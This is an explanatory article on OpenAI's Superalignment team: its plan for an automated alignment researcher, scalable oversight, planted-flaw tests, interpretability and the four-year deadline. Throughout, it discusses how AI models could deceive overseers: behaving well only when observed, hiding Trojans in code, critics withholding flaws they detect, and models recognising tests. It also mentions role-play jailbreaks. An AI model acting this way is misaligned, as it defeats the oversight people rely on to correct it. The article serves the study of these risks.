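# OpenAI's Superalignment Team and Its Four-Year Goal

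## What was the Superalignment team, and what problem was it given?

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and set it the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four-year period, which runs until July 2027.

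Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. It is separate from ability. A chatbot that can answer a question correctly may still give a confident false answer because confident answers please its users.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much smarter than humans. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes it as smarter than all humans combined. Leike told the podcast host Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he pictured a system that might also think much faster than people and run as many copies that work together. Superintelligence goes well beyond OpenAI's stated aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Sutskever and Leike explained in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that they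 chose the word to set a harder target because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop.

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer that compute had played a major role in all the big advances in deep learning over the previous ten years. He expected this to be true, to some extent, of alignment research too.

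### Why human feedback might stop working

In 2023 the usual way to align a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and use its predictions to train the chatbot to give answers that score well. This lets them train on far more answers than people could read, but the reward model's only source of information about which answers are good or bad is the original human judgements.

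RLHF had worked better than Leike expected. OpenAI used it to train its first InstructGPT models, which were forerunners of ChatGPT. Leike told Filan that, on real tasks customers were paying for, people preferred these models to an untuned model a hundred times larger. This was one of his reasons for optimism about alignment in general. But he thought RLHF would fail for superintelligence because it assumes that people understand what the system is doing.

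Suppose a code reviewer has to rate two programs that a chatbot has written to handle a shop's refunds. One is tidy and well commented but miscalculates refunds on discounted items, while the other is clumsy but correct. The reviewer tests both on a few ordinary sales, gets the same totals, and prefers the tidy one without noticing the bug. From this rating, the reward model learns to score tidy code higher but learns nothing about discounts, and the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to write the faulty program next time.

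A patient programmer would find that bug, but the worry behind Superalignment was about work that people could not check however long they spent on it. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a later call for outside research proposals, gives the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code that people could not reliably judge safe or unsafe to run. Leike told Wiblin that AI systems keep improving while the people who judge them do not, so the share of a model's work that people can judge will shrink.

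Leike added that RLHF trains a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, whereas the aim is a model that avoids mistakes whether or not people would find them. The difference hardly matters as long as reviewers catch nearly everything, but it grows with every task on which they don't. In the extreme case, a system acts on people's intentions only while they are watching. Leike described the team's job as telling such a system apart from a truly aligned one when both look exactly the same under observation. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in mid-2023, was not smart enough to put a Trojan (code with a hidden harmful function) into a program without the user noticing, but future models might be.

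RLHF might still work when people can no longer judge the output, because training on cases that people can judge may carry over to cases they can't. Leike gave Filan one example of training that carried over and one of training that didn't. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English instructions, but the model also followed instructions in other languages, though it sometimes wrote a summary in English when asked for one in German. ChatGPT had learned to refuse help with crimes, but users still got that help by asking it to play a role. Leike didn't know why following instructions carried over and refusing didn't, and he didn't think anyone else knew either. In the announcement, he and Sutskever included favourable generalization among the assumptions that could break down in future, along with models' inability to detect and undermine supervision during training.

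Leike told Wiblin that the team was setting out to solve alignment problems "that we don't really have yet". He agreed that in 2023 people could still mostly tell a good answer from a bad one, because ChatGPT's tasks were not very complex.

### The announcement of July 2023

The problem, as Sutskever and Leike put it, was how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. They wrote that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and that existing techniques would not scale to one. They thought superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems, but could also lead to the disempowerment of humanity or to human extinction.

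They wrote that superintelligence seemed far off, but that they believed it could arrive "this decade". By December, OpenAI had loosened this to "within the next ten years" in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which presented the team's first paper. That moved the outer limit from about 2030 to 2033. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk that previewed the same paper, Burns (2023) said the team existed because its members thought smarter-than-human systems were possible in the relatively near future.

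Some people at OpenAI had a particular reason to think so. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an internal research project produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through their own chain of thought. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. He was recalling this three years later, and a lifetime is much longer than a decade, but his account suggests that the announcement's talk of superintelligence was more than publicity.

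OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem within four years. It pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured to the effort over that period, though Kahn's sources say the team never received anything close to that. An automated alignment researcher, a roughly human-level AI system, was to do much of the research, but people would first have to align it well enough to trust it with the work.

The announcement was also a recruiting notice. Sutskever and Leike called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. That description treats alignment as a problem that engineers can work on by experimenting with existing models. Leike conceded to Filan, however, that the problem was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed a lot about which directions were the most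 promising.

OpenAI still does not consider the problem solved. Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, wrote in his essay of 6 September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reproduces the passage.

### Where the team came from, and what it left to others

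Leike spent four years at DeepMind, another AI laboratory, working on RLHF and related methods before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. He told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team had two parts in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that had not yet arisen in any model. ChatGPT then became a big product that needed a lot of RLHF work. The alignment team was never the right place for that work, and other teams across the company took it over. The scalable half essentially became Superalignment. Leike said that the new name was meant to stress the focus on superintelligence and did not imply a low opinion of work on current models.

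Most of the previous alignment team joined the new one, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI also joined. Much of the programme predated the team. AIwire notes that the alignment team under Leike had already been working on AI systems that assist human evaluators and AI systems that do alignment research. In July 2023, OpenAI added a deadline, a pledge of resources and the chief scientist's time.

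The team was small, with about 20 people in July 2023 by Leike's estimate. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. According to Kahn, it had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. Leike guessed that more than a hundred people at OpenAI, possibly several hundred, were doing what had once been practical alignment. On those rough figures, the company had at least five people aligning its current models for each one working on future models.

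OpenAI gave the team a narrow remit. Other groups remained responsible for the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, and for misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and users' addiction to AI or overreliance on it. Leike told Wiblin that the people working on ChatGPT would keep fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and looking for ways to detect abuse automatically. The Decoder's *Superalignment*, a news report on the announcement, mentioned growing criticism that talk of extinction was a distraction from the present dangers of AI. The division of labour partly answers that criticism, since other groups at the company worked on present dangers, but it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to each kind of work.

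Leike told Filan that the team's task was the technical one of aligning "one AI system to one set of human values". He considered what those values should be, and how society should choose them, a separate question that also needed an answer. The team could have fully met its goal without doing anything to prevent a future he sketched, in which AI systems are faithfully aligned with corporations, the corporations are not aligned with people, and things go badly wrong while every economic measure looks good.

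Leike also did not want the Superalignment team to be the final judge of whether OpenAI's systems were safe. The team might produce techniques that auditors could use, he said, but an audit has to be independent of the company being audited, and his team was part of OpenAI.

Although the team worked separately from current products, it still needed some sign that its research was useful. Leike thought that if the work was going well, its methods should help align OpenAI's next model, GPT-5. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem and expected many other teams to contribute, from developing methods to scaling them up.

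### Timeline

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, the four-year goal and the compute pledge.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returns after a staff revolt. Kahn reports that Sutskever never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until the following May.
- 14 December 2023: The team releases its first paper, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. OpenAI opens a $10 million programme of grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.
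- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave within days of each other. Leike writes on 17 May that the day before was his last, in a post that Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduces. OpenAI no longer has a separate Superalignment team, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), and moves its work into other research groups.
- July 2027: The four years run out.

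## How was an AI researcher supposed to solve the problem?

Leike told Wiblin that aligning a superintelligence might be too hard for any human alive today. The plan was for people to solve an easier problem, aligning a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers. Copies of that system would then work out how to align something more capable.

The plan ran in this order:

1. Developers build a model capable enough to do alignment research.
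2. The Superalignment team aligns the model well enough for people to trust its research. The result is the automated alignment researcher.
3. OpenAI runs a very large number of copies.
4. The copies work out how to align the next, more capable model, and people check that the method works.
5. The new model takes over the research, and the cycle repeats up to superintelligence.

Leike argued that aligning the next generation of model, which he called "GPT-N+1", is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If people can do it, then so can an AI system as smart as those people, so neither people nor AI systems ever have to align something vastly smarter than themselves. But every step has to succeed, so people must be confident each time that the new model is aligned enough to use for alignment research. If they are wrong once, a misaligned model will help design its successor's training,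 and later models may inherit the fault.

Leike expected the eventual alignment methods to look quite different from those of 2023. He told Filan that they might include formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, though he didn't know what was feasible. He expected the first automated researchers to start instead by aligning the next version of themselves.

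The team itself had to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. Wiblin thought many readers had taken the announcement as a plan to train a very good machine learning researcher. Leike replied that such models would arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, and that his team wanted to be ready to use them safely. A misaligned model could write papers recommending methods that look good but would give it, or later systems, more power over people.

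"Human-level" was a loose description, because GPT-4 could recall more facts than any person but was bad at arithmetic, and Leike expected later models to be just as uneven. He therefore pictured AI taking over one kind of task after another while people concentrated on the rest. He expected the wider industry to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as coding and running experiments. His team would concentrate on tasks particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments might improve human oversight. The team had already tried GPT-4 as a research assistant and found it wasn't smart enough to be much use.

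### Where the plan came from

Leike had published the idea in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in a post titled "A minimal viable product for alignment". Start-ups call the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use a minimal viable product. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. He told Filan that he had once thought alignment meant aligning superintelligence directly, which seemed hard. He said this easier goal was one of his main reasons for optimism.

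By August 2022, using AI to do alignment research was OpenAI's stated approach. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that no known solution would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The work had three pillars: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research.

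OpenAI gave several reasons to think an AI system that did alignment research would be easier to align than AGI. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and it would not need unrestricted internet access. Language models had also learned a great deal about human values from their training text, and by default they did not pursue goals of their own.

The three also admitted that their approach gave too little weight to robustness (whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to trick it) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and OpenAI was underinvesting in both. The July 2023 announcement included both in the plan as ways of checking a model after training, and added a test of whether those checks worked.

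### How much faster research could go

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits how fast the research can go. Suppose, for example, that a research project takes one person 100 hours. If AI does 99% of the work without taking up any of the person's time, the person spends one hour on each project and can complete 100 projects in the time one used to take. At 99.9%, the person can complete 1,000.

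This assumes that nobody has to check the results. Suppose checking takes 4% of the original time, or four hours a project. The person now spends five hours on each, and the gain falls from 100-fold to 20-fold:

gain = 1 / (share of the work people still do + checking time as a share of the original) = 1 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20

With checking at 4%, automating 99.9% of the work raises the gain from 20-fold to only about 24-fold, and full automation raises it to 25-fold. Halving the checking time instead raises it to 33-fold. Once AI does nearly all the research, cutting the checking time helps more than automating the rest.

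OpenAI had expected this shift. In the August 2022 post, Leike and his co-authors wrote that human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' work and less producing their own. But Leike told Filan that AI progress might become very fast, and that automated researchers could then keep up by doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. At the 4% rate, checking just one thousand years' worth would take 40 years of human labour. Finishing that in a week would take about 2,000 people, many times the size of Leike's team, so AI would have to do much of the checking too.

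### Training a model on work that people struggle to judge

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In the simplest method, critique, one model does the work, another writes comments on what is wrong with it, and a person reads both before giving a rating. In the earlier shop refund example, a critique might point out that the tidy program refunds the full price of discounted items. The reviewer could then test one discounted sale, see the mistake and mark the program down, which would give the reward model the information it had lacked.

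OpenAI's main direction in 2022 was recursive reward modelling. People first train an assistant on an easier job, such as finding bugs. That assistant then helps them judge a model that does a harder job, and that model can help them judge something harder still. Researchers had also proposed debate, in which two models argue about a question and a person decides which made the more useful points, and decomposition, in which people break a task into pieces small enough to judge. Leike had guesses about which method would work best, but he wanted to try them all and measure the results. He also wanted methods that improved as the team used more compute.

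Even with this help, people could look at only a sample of what a model did. Leike originally proposed drawing the sample at random, so that the work people checked would be similar to the work they didn't. He wanted to avoid relying on models to generalize to different and harder tasks, because neural networks often generalize badly and researchers don't understand generalization well. By July 2023 he had changed his mind, partly because Sutskever kept asking what the team could do if it did understand generalization.

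Collin Burns led that research. In one early experiment, the researchers divided questions into easy ones, which a small model answered correctly, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They trained a larger model on only the easy questions and looked for ways to improve its answers to the hard ones. They also tried training the larger model on the small model's flawed answers, which became the subject of the team's first paper. If the method worked, people could train a model on questions they were sure of and get its best answer to questions they couldn't judge, such as whether a program contained a hidden flaw.

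### Planted flaws and the discriminator-critique gap

To find out whether critiques help, researchers need to know which pieces of work are faulty, and on the hardest tasks nobody can tell them. Leike's solution was to have a person or a model deliberately add a subtle flaw to a piece of work, so that researchers know the altered version is worse even if the original was imperfect. They then pick one of the two versions at random and ask a judge whether it has a problem. By comparing judges who have AI help with judges who don't, they can measure how much difference the help makes.

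OpenAI had already tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found 50% more flaws on average. The improvement held when OpenAI asked people to write summaries that looked plausible but were wrong, which is encouraging because a deceptive model would produce similar work. But readers can confirm a mistake in a summary by checking the original text, which they can't do with alignment research.

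A critic may also fail to report a flaw it could have detected. To measure this, researchers take two copies of the same base model. They train one, the discriminator, to tell flawed work from sound work, and ask the other, the critic, to write critiques. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how often the discriminator detects a flaw and how often the critic points it out.

Suppose researchers plant one bug in each of 100 programs. The discriminator flags 90 of the programs and raises few false alarms on bug-free code, but the critic describes the planted bug in only 60. The gap is 30 percentage points, so in about 30 programs the model could detect a problem that its critique didn't mention. Leike said a large gap would be very worrying, because it would show that oversight was missing a lot or that the assistant wasn't trying very hard to help.

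A small gap is harder to interpret. If the discriminator and the critic each catch the same 60 bugs, the gap is zero, but 40 programs still have bugs that neither has found. The measure is most useful against sabotage. Leike reasoned that if a model hides a Trojan in a program, another copy of that model can presumably recognise it. A small gap would then give people some confidence that the copy would report it.

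This depends on the discriminator bringing out whatever the model can detect. Leike thought it would, because the training can adjust every part of the network and so can use information stored anywhere in it. In a deliberately unrealistic calculation, he supposed that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, registered whether code was bad. The number of examples needed to find it would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If each example ruled out half the candidates, 19 would be enough to find one neuron among 300,000. Real networks spread information across many neurons, as Leike acknowledged, so more examples would be needed.

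### Checking the result

A model that has learned to satisfy its judges may still not be aligned, so the plan included checks that were not used in training. Leike compared this to the standard machine learning rule against training a model on its test data. If researchers find signs of deception inside a model and train it until the signs disappear, they may only have taught it to deceive in a way their tools can't detect. Leike said they should treat the finding as a failed test instead of training the model to remove the signs.

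One check was an automated search for bad behaviour. Another was automated interpretability, which uses AI models to explain what goes on inside other AI models. Leike thought AI researchers had a great advantage over people who study the brain, because they can measure or change every value in a network exactly. The hard part is making sense of the measurements.

OpenAI had published a first attempt shortly before it set up the team. Researchers ran text through GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each piece. GPT-4 read each neuron's record and wrote an explanation of what that neuron did. To score the explanation, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's responses to new text. They did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons and found, for example, one that responded to mentions of Canada.

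Most of the explanations were poor. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many neurons, so Leike suspected that the neuron was the wrong unit to explain. He still valued the method because it covered every part of a model in detail, which people could never do by hand. But he told Filan that interpretability was "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He said people might align a model without understanding its insides, and he couldn't explain well how understanding them would be enough to align it.

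The last part of the plan was adversarial testing of all these methods. The team would deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether the team's checks caught it. For safety, the model's secret goal would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase or running a command that did nothing. The model would have to hide this goal from its overseers, and the researchers could easily tell whether it had succeeded. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into a building and shake the owner's hand.

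The researchers would also record how much help the model needed to avoid detection. If it succeeded only with many hints, a model that deceived people on its own would probably not appear soon. If it succeeded easily, the checks were too weak. Such a test is limited because researchers choose how to make the model misaligned, and a model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently.

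### The objections of 2023

The most common worry was that any AI system able to do alignment research would already be dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level AI researcher "sounds like a dangerous system", and that OpenAI would probably meet some of the problems of superalignment at this first step. Filan pointed out that the system would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well. He asked what would be left for it to solve if people could align a system like that. OpenAI's 2022 list of the plan's limitations included the possibility that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

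Leike replied that nobody could be sure in which order AI systems would gain these abilities, so researchers should measure them. They could compare a model's usefulness for research with its ability to deceive people or copy itself out of the company's computers. He also thought the work didn't require a system with long-term goals. It could consist of small tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, which people would combine into larger projects. A model trained this way might be less capable, but it wouldn't have to compete with commercial products.

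Filan doubted that anyone could choose a good next experiment without thinking about the whole project. Leike answered that people could include the broader goal in the instructions and judge each suggestion when the model made it, without training the model to bring about a result years later. This reduces the danger from each task but is less reassuring about the combined system, because a program that strings together thousands of small tasks can work towards a distant goal even if no single task does.

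A related concern was that the same system could speed up AI development in general and so bring superintelligence closer. Leike said that training a large new model took months, during which people could use the existing one for alignment. He added that far more people worked on making AI more capable than on alignment, so an equal benefit to both groups would help alignment more. That is true if both gain the same amount of labour. If 20 alignment researchers and 400 other researchers each gain 1,000 AI colleagues as a group, the second group goes from 20 times the size of the first to less than 1.4 times. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the second group still does 20 times as much work. The outcome depends on how much compute a company gives to each kind of work.

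Filan also asked whether AI-written critiques might repeat the fault of RLHF. People could reward critiques that only sound right, then use the resulting critic to train an even more persuasive one. Leike called this an important and valid concern, and one of the key things the team had to work out. He proposed testing for it with planted flaws and deliberately deceptive models. When Filan asked whether a discriminator might also learn only what looks wrong to people, Leike said that people could check why an altered version was worse, which is easier than finding the flaw. He conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for the result. The tests can only show how well a critic catches the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

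The disagreement among alignment experts also left it unclear whose judgement should train the AI. Leike accepted that the field was immature, and he didn't want to rely on experts' ratings because the experts might be wrong and their time was expensive. AI-assisted amateurs could replace them, but in a small trial, people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask the assistant that was meant to help them find bugs.

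Planting flaws avoids some of this, because researchers can know they have made a piece of work worse without agreeing on the right answer. But the experts disagreed mainly about which directions were worth pursuing. A paper can be free of errors and still pursue an unproductive direction, and a bad direction is much harder to plant than a bug. Choosing directions was also among the tasks the team most wanted to automate.

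Some critics rejected the plan altogether. Liron Shapira, the founder of Relationship Hero, wrote an opinion piece in The Information titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Leike discussed stopping with Wiblin that summer, though not in reply to Shapira. He said OpenAI could stop training more capable models, but its competitors might carry on. If the leading laboratories all agreed to stop, new companies could take their place, and better chips would keep making it cheaper to train powerful models. He would welcome more time but didn't want to count on it. This is a good reason to work on alignment whether or not there is a pause, but not a reason for OpenAI to keep building more capable models in the meantime.

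### Is research easier to judge than to do?

The plan assumed that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it. If they can't evaluate it, they can't tell whether the automated researcher is helping them. Leike gave Filan several comparisons. Choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one, and judging whether an employee is doing well takes a manager less effort than doing the employee's job. Reviewing a scientific paper takes much less work than writing it. Many problems in computer science, such as a large sudoku, have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

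These examples support the premise to different degrees. Anyone can verify a finished sudoku with certainty by checking every row, column and box. A phone buyer or an employer mostly learns from experience whether the choice was good, and can return the phone or dismiss the employee, but people might not get a second chance with a misaligned superintelligence. Checking research is less certain still. Leike told Wiblin that some scientists had published fake research for decades before anyone found out. He also said that people are terrible at finding bugs in code, which is much closer than a sudoku to what the automated researcher would produce.

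Judging is also harder when the author may be trying to deceive the judge. An honest researcher doesn't hide mistakes, so some will be easy to see, but a deceptive system would put its flaws where reviewers were least likely to look. Training on human ratings could teach it where that was. The premise may therefore hold for ordinary research but fail in the case the team feared most. Leike hoped that an AI assistant about as capable as the author would give the reviewer a fair chance of finding the flaws.

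He also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they can't safely adopt one that a human wrote either, so giving up on automation would not remove the problem. This is persuasive for a single proposal, but human researchers produce relatively few, and the field can spend years testing each one. The automated researcher would produce far more than people could examine at that pace, and people would have less reason to trust its motives.

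How well the premise holds probably depends on the kind of research. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, chose to test automated alignment on failures that often have public benchmarks, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Leike has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. The premise has not yet been tested on superhuman models, where the plan needs it to hold.

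## What would have counted as success, and why four years?

OpenAI's announcement said the team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and also to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike told Filan that the first was an "instrumental goal", which the team was pursuing because nobody yet knew how to align superintelligence. The team could therefore have built a trustworthy automated researcher by July 2027 and still have missed the second goal.

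When Filan asked what the core technical challenges were, Leike answered that they were the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. He didn't divide these into parts. "Technical" excluded the choice of values, which Leike treated as a separate question. "Core" is harder to interpret because the announcement didn't list the core challenges. If the team had found a reliable way to detect deception but no way to train it out of a model, people could have disagreed about whether training it out was a core challenge.

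The closest thing to a definition of success is in a footnote, where Sutskever and Leike wrote that part of the job was to "convince the machine learning and safety community", with evidence and arguments, that the team had succeeded. This condition is demanding because the team could not meet it by satisfying itself or OpenAI. Leike told Filan that people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. He considered it the team's main responsibility to convince the scientific or safety community instead.

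Although the goal had a criterion, it lacked an endpoint, meaning a condition stated in advance that lets outsiders tell whether a programme has reached its goal. OpenAI did not name a test the methods had to pass or a score they had to reach. It also did not say who belonged to the community, how many of them had to agree, or how anyone would ask them. If OpenAI published a method in June 2027 that most machine learning researchers accepted but most alignment specialists did not, readers could not tell from the announcement whether the problem counted as solved.

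In the same footnote, Sutskever and Leike wrote that if the team did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions, they hoped its findings would at least help OpenAI and others plan. They did not quantify that level of confidence.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, an early response to the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have liked a discussion of exactly what the final result had to look like. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and wanted OpenAI to admit that telling whether it had succeeded would be extremely difficult.

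### Why four years

Leike gave Filan two reasons for the deadline. The team wanted an ambitious goal that still felt achievable, and it wanted a solution that would arrive in time to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. Leike also wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, that there was a lot of uncertainty about how much time was left and that he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon". These are mainly reasons why a solution might be needed by 2027, rather than estimates of how long the research would take.

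Leike worked backwards from the deadline to two milestones, results due by a stated date on the way to the final aim:

- Mid-2025: The team has a good idea of which techniques could align an automated researcher, and is confident that they would produce a system people could trust with a lot of work. Nearly all the remaining work is engineering.
- Mid-2026: The automated researcher is mostly finished, provided that sufficiently capable models exist.
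- Mid-2027: The problem of aligning superintelligence is solved.

This gave people two years to settle the research questions and a third year to build the automated researcher. The automated researcher then had about one year to do what Leike thought might be beyond any living human. A year is very little time for human research, so the last step was plausible only if automation worked almost as well as Leike hoped, doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. The first two dates have passed, and OpenAI dissolved the team before both.

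The team set exact dates for loosely defined results. Only the team could report whether it had "a good sense" of the right techniques or felt confident in them. It could sincerely have announced that it had met the 2025 milestone even if outsiders found its methods unconvincing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is much more pessimistic than Leike, publicly asked him how the team would know if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on parts of the research, such as scalable oversight, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology was developing. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to measure progress on superintelligence by the alignment of current models. The team existed because methods that work on current models might fail on later ones. He added that a method that eventually works might also fail on GPT-5 because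 GPT-5 isn't capable enough to use it.

In the comments under the article, Leike agreed that making GPT-5 more aligned would not amount to solving superintelligence alignment. But he argued that the techniques for aligning an automated researcher had to start working on some earlier model, and that GPT-5 was a good candidate. This is a fair defence of GPT-5 as a test for the automated researcher, but it leaves the final aim of aligning superintelligence without a comparable test.

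### What could move the deadline

The schedule depended on how fast AI improved. Leike told Filan that if progress slowed, there might be no model good enough to do useful alignment research. The project would then take longer, but "for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, superintelligence might arrive before the four years were over, and the team would have to change its plan. The aim was to finish before superintelligence arrived, and July 2027 was a guess at a date that would be early enough.

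That is a sensible way to plan for safety, but it makes the deadline harder to enforce. A team might have no automated researcher in 2027 because the available models are too weak, or because they are strong enough but nobody knows how to make them trustworthy. Only the second is a failure of alignment research. The two may look alike to outsiders, and a company would have a reason to prefer the more flattering explanation.

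Filan asked what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but interpretability or scalable oversight turned out to be harder than expected. Leike answered that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal", and that the team was accountable for it. He said what happened next would depend on the state of the world, including whether people could get more time and whether the whole approach had been misguided. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

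The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to face a penalty for failure as well as admit it. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he called for a binding commitment that OpenAI would abandon research on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to stop at some threshold, but he worried that it would give the company a strong motive to conclude that its safety team had succeeded. That danger is greatest when the company judges the result itself, as OpenAI would have done. A penalty of this kind therefore needs an outside judge, and OpenAI had not named one.

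### Why success would be hard to recognise

A method for aligning superintelligence can't be tested directly, because no superintelligence exists, and if one did, a failed test might be a catastrophe. All the evidence therefore has to come from weaker systems, together with an argument that the results will carry over. Leike accepted this limit, telling Filan that the team probably couldn't get all the way to aligning superintelligence with its metrics, but had a good chance of getting to an automated researcher.

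Even on an existing system, a clean test result proves less than it appears to. Suppose researchers watch a model do 1,000 tasks and find no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves at random with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is:

(1 − p)^1,000

This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.3%. The clean result is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% standard, with a model that misbehaves in three of every 1,000 tasks. If copies of that model were given a million tasks in total, they could misbehave in about 3,000 of them.

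That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the researchers notice every failure. Both assumptions fail if a deceptive model can tell when it is being tested. In guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether their models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds for blocking, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

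Leike's greatest worry was that nobody would know how aligned a system was. He told Filan that the case is easy if every expert considers a system unsafe, because nobody will release it. He feared a case where a company thinks its new system is probably aligned but a few experts are still worried. Each week of delay costs the company something like a billion dollars. It waits a week, then another, and the experts' tests remain inconclusive. Filan pointed out that waiting could also make people less safe if the system could have been doing alignment research in the meantime.

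Leike's remedy was to get very good at measuring alignment. Agreeing on an endpoint beforehand would also help, because people could then decide how much doubt to accept before money depended on the answer.

Other critics doubted that work on alignment could ever be finished. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make things reliable by continuous refinement. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. She contrasted alignment with P versus NP, an open question in mathematics that one correct proof would settle. In her view, the goal was to keep avoiding catastrophic harm as AI systems became more powerful.

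Leike had some sympathy with this. He wrote, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quoted, that "alignment is not binary", and his plan already involved aligning one generation of models after another. But continuous refinement doesn't rule out a definite standard. Engineers never finish making jet engines safer, yet regulators still decide whether a particular engine may fly. An equivalent for alignment would be deciding whether a particular system may be used for a particular purpose.

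### The case for leaving the goal open

There were good reasons not to commit to a test of success in 2023. Habryka criticized the plan, but he thought that by the time anyone can describe a problem like this briefly, most of the work is done. As an example, he asked what short blog post Albert Einstein could have written before he discovered relativity. OpenAI also expected its research priorities to change substantially as it learned more, and it expected to add new research areas.

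A test chosen too early can also direct effort to the wrong place. If OpenAI had promised, for example, to raise the score of its GPT-2 neuron explanations to a stated level by 2027, it would have tied the team to single neurons, which Leike already suspected were the wrong unit to study. He told Filan that the score was useful because it showed researchers whether a change had made their method better or worse, but a measure can do that and still be a poor definition of success.

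Sutskever's way of working may also have influenced the four-year goal. Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher, wrote that Sutskever believes every problem is solvable and keeps trying approaches until one works, rather than setting down his assumptions so that others can prove them wrong. Ozair thought it was better to believe mistakenly that the team could succeed in four years than to believe it couldn't and never try.

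Smaller results are easier to define in advance. Leike told Filan that a really impressive result in interpretability would be discovering something nobody had known about a reward model the size of GPT-4, ideally that it was rewarding behaviour people didn't want.

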